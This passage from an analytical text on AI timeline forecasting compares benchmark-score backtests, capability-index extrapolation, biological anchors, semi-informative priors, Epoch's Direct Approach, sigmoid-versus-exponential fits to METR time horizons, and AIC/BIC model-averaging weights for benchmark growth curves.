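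Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review the main approaches: expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on compute, and trend extrapolation. They say the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against, and recommend bringing in econometricians, among others.

### From an index to benchmark scores

The closest thing to a diffusion-index backtest on AI data comes from Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025). They compared six ways to predict the benchmark scores of frontier models, starting from either training compute or release date. Two of the routes go straight to the score through an S-shaped curve. The other four have two steps:

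1. Fit a straight line from compute or date to a measure of general capability, using only models that were at the frontier.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve from that measure to the benchmark score, using all models.

The capability measure is either the first principal component of the other benchmarks' scores or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

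The data covered 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each route on the first group to predict the second, on the first two to predict the third, and on the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the root mean squared error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Capability measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
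|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using the first component as an intermediate step reduced the error of a forecast from release date by about a third. As in a diffusion index, the component combines several noisy scores, so a single odd result has less influence on the trend. In a separate test, Pimpale and colleagues left the target benchmark out of the component and computed the weights only from models released by the forecast date, which avoids two common kinds of hindsight.

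The ranking of the routes is less certain than it looks in the table. Few models are at the frontier in any one group, some of the test windows were only two months long, and the best of six routes will look good partly by luck. The test is therefore weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead. The leaderboard also measures how well models that anyone can download answer questions, whereas the aim was to forecast how well the best models work as agents.

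For those forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best route, from date to Elo rating to score, because most frontier models have an Elo rating but many lack the benchmark scores needed for the component. They forecast three benchmarks for January 2026:

| Benchmark | Simple agents | Best agents |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
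| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | No forecast |

The difference between the columns comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 62% with the best public scaffold known to use that model. This gap is over three times the backtest's typical error for the chosen route, so a forecast that doesn't specify the scaffold is hard to interpret.

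It also makes the forecasts hard to score. The top result on a leaderboard in January 2026 fairly tests only the forecast for the best agents. To test the other forecast, someone would have to run the newer models in the original simple scaffold. Even the forecast for the best agents mixes results from scaffolds that use very different amounts of computation per task.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They forecast an RE-Bench score of 1 in December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The second interval is nearly eight years wide because only eight models had RE-Bench scores. Neither interval accounts for the shift to reasoning models, which was already under way. Most of the models in the fit came before that shift, and the researchers warned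 that progress could be faster than they forecast.

### Extrapolating the capabilities index

Ho and colleagues forecast the index itself, using the method behind the ECI. On their scale, the frontier score rose by 0.55 a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending that trend gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. That increase is about three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

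They tested the approach by fitting a line to the data available at the start of September 2024 and extending it for a year. The forecast was slightly too low. This was a deliberately hard test, because the first reasoning models appeared that month and every later frontier model in the data was a reasoning model. But it is only one forecast, and they estimated the capability scores from all the data, not just the data available in 2024.

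The published index allows a rough check of the forecast against later progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart in the ECI, so one unit is about 24 points. The forecast of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 points a year, with an interval from 11 to 16. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the trend for reasoning models is 14 points a year, which is within that interval. Both estimates include the models released between late 2024 and late 2025, so this is weaker confirmation than a comparison with entirely new data.

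Converting the index into something more concrete adds another source of error. Ho and colleagues fitted this relation between capability C and METR's time horizon in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

It implies that the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, however, the time horizon doubled every 2.5 points. The relation may have changed, but the measurement is too noisy to tell. A true time horizon of about 6.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 would fit the old relation, and the published interval includes that value.

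A small error in the index also produces a large error in the time horizon. The formula gives about 1,900 hours at 4.4 units and about 920 hours at 4.2. Ho and colleagues' own forecast for October 2028 is a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

A forecaster can also ask what would happen to the index if spending on compute stopped growing. Ho and colleagues model capability as

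C = k ln(F) + b

where F is training compute and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Llama models and got an average of 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. If compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year, it contributes another 0.23 to 0.27, and the two parts add up to roughly the 0.55 trend. The agreement isn't independent evidence, because b is defined as whatever part of capability compute doesn't explain.

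On these estimates, holding training compute constant would cut growth in the index from 0.55 to about 0.3 units a year, or 7 ECI points. The plausible range is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5, mainly because k differs between the Llama families. The calculation assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without more compute, which may not be true if researchers need compute to test their ideas.

A forecaster could also use the index to detect a change in the trend. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress and checked how soon fitting a line with one break would detect it. With moderate noise, this took two to three months. But when the rate had not changed, the method still gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If a real doubling has a 10% chance of happening in a given period, and the method never misses one, an alarm would mean only a 23% chance that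 progress had sped up, so the forecaster would need other evidence before switching to a steeper line.

### Biological anchors

The best-known averaged forecast is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, and when developers could afford it. Nobody knew the first number, so Cotra used several guesses based on biology, called anchors. Some start from the amount of computation a human brain performs, and one starts from the computation performed by all animal brains over evolutionary history.

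Cotra chose the weights by judgement. According to a summary by Epoch AI, the anchors together got 90%, and the remaining 10% was for the possibility that all of them were far too low. In BMA terms, that 10% is a rough allowance for the true model not being on the list. The weights work like prior probabilities, not posterior probabilities calculated from the record of AI progress.

The forecast's median was in the early 2050s. By 2022 Cotra had shortened her own estimate to 2040, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that even the 2040s now look late. It attributes most of the error to the growth rate, not to the anchors or their weights. Cotra expected effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Algorithmic efficiency tripled each year instead of growing by about 30% as she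 had assumed, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap on a log scale.

The forecast date depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose transformative AI needs 10¹² times the effective compute of 2020. Developers would reach that level in about 22 years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, but in about 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the anchor, the estimate of how much compute is needed, changes the date by only one or two years. Astral Codex Ten likewise finds that using only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result.

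Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which had six data points. In that study, the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, which means efficiency improved by 68% a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can yet do. She said she had researched this part of the forecast least.

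Marius Hobbhahn had pointed out the related fault that the forecast used single values for growth rates instead of distributions. Averaging over anchors accounts for uncertainty about the anchors but not about anything held fixed in all of them. As a result, the forecast gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median estimate. BMA has the same problem when every model on the list shares a wrong assumption.

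This assessment depends on whether current opinion is right about the date, because nobody can yet check the predicted date against an outcome. The growth rates are firmer evidence, although they rest on outside estimates of compute.

### Updating on the absence of AGI

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) comes closer to BMA because it uses data to revise its weights by Bayes' rule. It forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. The framework uses only the inputs to AI research and the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020, deliberately ignoring how close AGI seems to be.

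In its simplest form, each year since 1956 is a trial that could have produced AGI. The forecaster doesn't know the chance of success per trial and starts from an average guess of 1/X. After n failures, under Davidson's preferred prior, the chance for the next trial falls to 1/(X + n). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (X + n + m − 1)

There were 64 trials from 1956 to the end of 2020, and there will be 16 more by the end of 2036. If X is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule of succession sets X to 2, which gives 20%. Davidson rejects this value of X because it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research.

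Since X is a guess, the forecaster can average over several values. For each value, the chance of seeing no AGI in the first n trials is (X − 1)/(X + n − 1), which is the marginal likelihood of the model with that X. The table starts with equal weights on three values.

| First-year chance (1/X) | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight after the update | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 12.4% |
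| 1/300 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 1.5% |

The update lowers the average forecast from 6.0% to 4.7%. The weights change little because "no AGI yet" is close to a single observation, and it had a fair chance under all three versions. With so little evidence, the forecast depends largely on the starting values.

Davidson's full forecast also counts trials in two other ways, by growth in the number of researcher-years and by growth in the compute used for the largest systems. These give higher probabilities because both inputs were growing fast, which puts many trials in the years to 2036. The central version starts with 30% on each of the three ways of counting and 10% on AGI being impossible. Davidson set these weights by intuition, then updated them on the fact that AGI had not yet been developed. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other reasonable choices give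 anything from 1% to 18%.

If 2026 ends without AGI, the simplest version with X = 300 will put the chance of AGI in the remaining ten years to 2036 at 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2%. Over the same years, Sarma and colleagues report, estimates from surveys, prediction markets and compute models all moved towards earlier dates. The framework's estimate moved the other way because it counts each year without AGI as one more failure, however rapid the progress. Davidson intended the result as a starting point for forecasters to update on other evidence. The ECI or time horizons would be obvious candidates, but updating on them requires a judgement about how likely such progress would be if AGI were near, compared with if it were far off.

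### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI published a third averaged forecast, the Direct Approach, in 2023. It replaces the biological anchors with a scaling law, which it uses to estimate how much compute a model would need to produce writing, such as a scientific paper, that is indistinguishable from a human expert's. It then projects spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate when that much effective compute will be available.

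The forecast averages over thousands of simulated futures instead of a short list of models. Each simulation draws one value for every uncertain input, and all the simulations count equally. Some of the input distributions come from past trends and others from polls of Epoch's staff. For example, nobody has good data on how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge to tell a model from an expert, so Epoch polled its staff. The median guess was 53 times as much, with most of the probability between 10 and 290 times.

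Epoch used data to revise the compute requirement only once, through a Bayesian update on the fact that training runs of up to about 10²⁵ operations had not produced transformative AI. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch then lowered the requirement by hand, multiplying its distance from 10²⁵ by 5/7 on a log scale, so a requirement of 10³² became 10³⁰. At the recent rate of algorithmic progress, this adjustment alone would bring the forecast date forward by several years.

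The published forecast gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084, with a median of 2029. A few months earlier in 2023, the median was 2036. Epoch had since raised its assumptions about investment and algorithmic progress, fixed errors in the code and changed other settings. Changes like these can improve a forecast, but they also mean the range from a single version understates the real uncertainty.

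Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, tested how much the model's inputs matter by replacing Epoch's assumptions about spending and algorithms with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier competitions, and 89 experts. The superforecasters' inputs moved the model's median from 2036 to 2065, and the experts' inputs moved it to 2052.

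Those inputs have been inaccurate so far. The superforecasters' range for growth in training spending was 6% to 11% a year, while Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch estimates that GPT-4 had already cost more than that before the tournament closed. Like Cotra, the superforecasters expected inputs to grow more slowly than they did.

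The tournament also shows how much a forecast can depend on the model's structure. With the superforecasters' inputs, the Direct Approach gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, they gave 3.75%. If their answer were a weighted average that included the Direct Approach, its weight could be at most 3.75/53, or 7%. For the experts, the limit is 25%. Part of the gap exists because the direct question used a stricter definition of transformative AI than the model did, requiring economic growth of at least 15% in a year. Varying the inputs of one model can't capture this disagreement, because the forecasters doubted the model itself.

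### Exponential or S-shaped growth?

In early 2026 a dispute began over which curve to fit to METR's time horizons. METR had fitted an exponential, with a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. The curve's inflection point, where the time horizon grows fastest in hours, was 6 June 2025. They presented a plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

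The two curves are hard to tell apart early on because a sigmoid far below its ceiling is almost exactly exponential. When it reaches 10% of the ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential it started on. The inflection point is then a little over three doublings away, or 22 months if the doubling time is seven months. Estimates of time horizons have intervals far wider than 10%, so a forecaster could easily miss the difference until the curve was close to its inflection.

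On the 15 frontier models in the data, the sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. It would be a mistake to compare the curves by putting these mean squared errors into BIC, which would give odds of about 40 million to one for the sigmoid, even with a penalty for its extra parameter.

First, METR fitted its curve to the logs of the time horizons, so its parameters weren't chosen to minimise errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. Second, the sum of squared errors in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256 to the sum, while missing a one-minute horizon by a factor of ten adds only 81. On the log scale, METR's line had an R² of 0.98. The weights therefore depend on whether the forecaster assumes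 that errors are about equal in minutes or in percentage terms. Equal percentage errors are more plausible for a series that has grown from seconds to hours.

Later measurements count against the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid never rises above twice its value at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection and has a time horizon of about 3 hours on METR's revised tasks, so the ceiling should be no higher than about 6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours and Claude Mythos has one of 16, both far above that ceiling. The seven-month exponential was also too slow. Starting from GPT-5, it would have reached only about 7 hours by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

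Forecasters can't use the sigmoid to predict a plateau if they have to refit it with a later inflection and a higher ceiling after each new AI model.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model, in which capability is the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The base-model sigmoid has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning sigmoid in June 2026. In this model, growth looks exponential as long as a new technology takes off when the last one levels off. The model's forecast matches METR's exponential until about July 2026, then plateaus unless there is another breakthrough.

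They support it with a theorem about a product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection, the product grows like e^(kx). After each one, the growth rate falls by about one unit, because one more technology has stopped improving. With three technologies, the rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. So growth from a fixed set of technologies slows in stages, whereas METR's doubling times got shorter. The model can fit that pattern only if new technologies keep arriving, and we can't tell from data on past models whether they will.

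New data may not soon show which forecast is right. The forecasts diverge only after July 2026, and a time horizon of 16 hours is already near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. If the measured time horizons stop rising, the cause could be the tasks rather than the models.

### Weights for benchmark growth curves

Krakauer's data allow a worked example of model averaging on real AI series. For each of five benchmarks, he took the best score achieved up to each date and fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve. The last two are both S-shaped, but the Gompertz approaches its ceiling more gradually. He compared the three fits by AIC, where lower is better.

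For MMLU, which had seven data points, the AIC values were 25.9 for the logistic, 26.1 for the Gompertz and 27.0 for the line. Each curve's weight is its exp(−AIC/2) divided by the sum of exp(−AIC/2) over all three curves. Relative to the logistic, the Gompertz gets exp(−0.1) = 0.90 and the line gets exp(−0.55) = 0.58. The weights are 0.40 for the logistic, 0.36 for the Gompertz and 0.23 for the line.

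BIC, the usual approximation to BMA, gives nearly the same answer as AIC here because its penalty per parameter is ln(7) = 1.95 rather than 2. The weights become 0.41, 0.37 and 0.22.

Both criteria assume a large sample, and seven points are very few for a curve with four parameters. The standard small-sample correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to AIC, where n is the number of points and k the number of parameters, including the noise variance. For MMLU it adds 60 to each S-shaped curve and only 8 to the line, a gap much larger than the original difference of about one. The last column of the table shows the line's weight after this correction.

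| Benchmark | Points | Logistic | Gompertz | Line | Line, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| MATH | 9 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

GPQA Diamond is the clearest example of how unstable the weights can be. The line has a weight of about 0.001 under ordinary AIC and 0.99 with the small-sample correction, but the corrected weight falls to 0.16 if the forecaster doesn't count the noise variance as a parameter. A forecast shouldn't depend on that counting convention, and when it does, the data contain too little information to set the weights.

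The corrected weights also make no sense for forecasting, because a rising straight line eventually passes 100%, the maximum score. Across all the models in Krakauer's data, scores rose by 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH. At those rates, a line starting at 90% would pass 100% in 13 months on MMLU and in under four months on MATH. The criteria don't account for this because they measure only how well each curve fits past scores.

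Averaging delays the point at which a forecast passes 100% but doesn't prevent it. The logistic curve for MMLU levels off at 94%. If the Gompertz curve does about the same, the average with weights of 0.40, 0.36 and 0.23 passes 100% when the straight line reaches 120%. The best-fitting curve for HumanEval, a Gompertz, has a ceiling of 104%. A forecaster can avoid this by setting the prior probability of curves that pass 100% to zero, or by fitting the log odds of a correct answer, log(s/(1 − s)) for a score s, which keeps every forecast below 100%.

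The data points aren't independent either. A running maximum can never fall, and a score that was high by luck stays in the series until another model beats it. The seven points for MMLU therefore contain less evidence than seven separate measurements would. If they contain half as much, the differences in log-likelihood halve while AIC's penalties stay the same. The weights then change from 0.40, 0.36 and 0.23 to 0.25, 0.24 and 0.51, and the line goes from the lowest weight to the highest.
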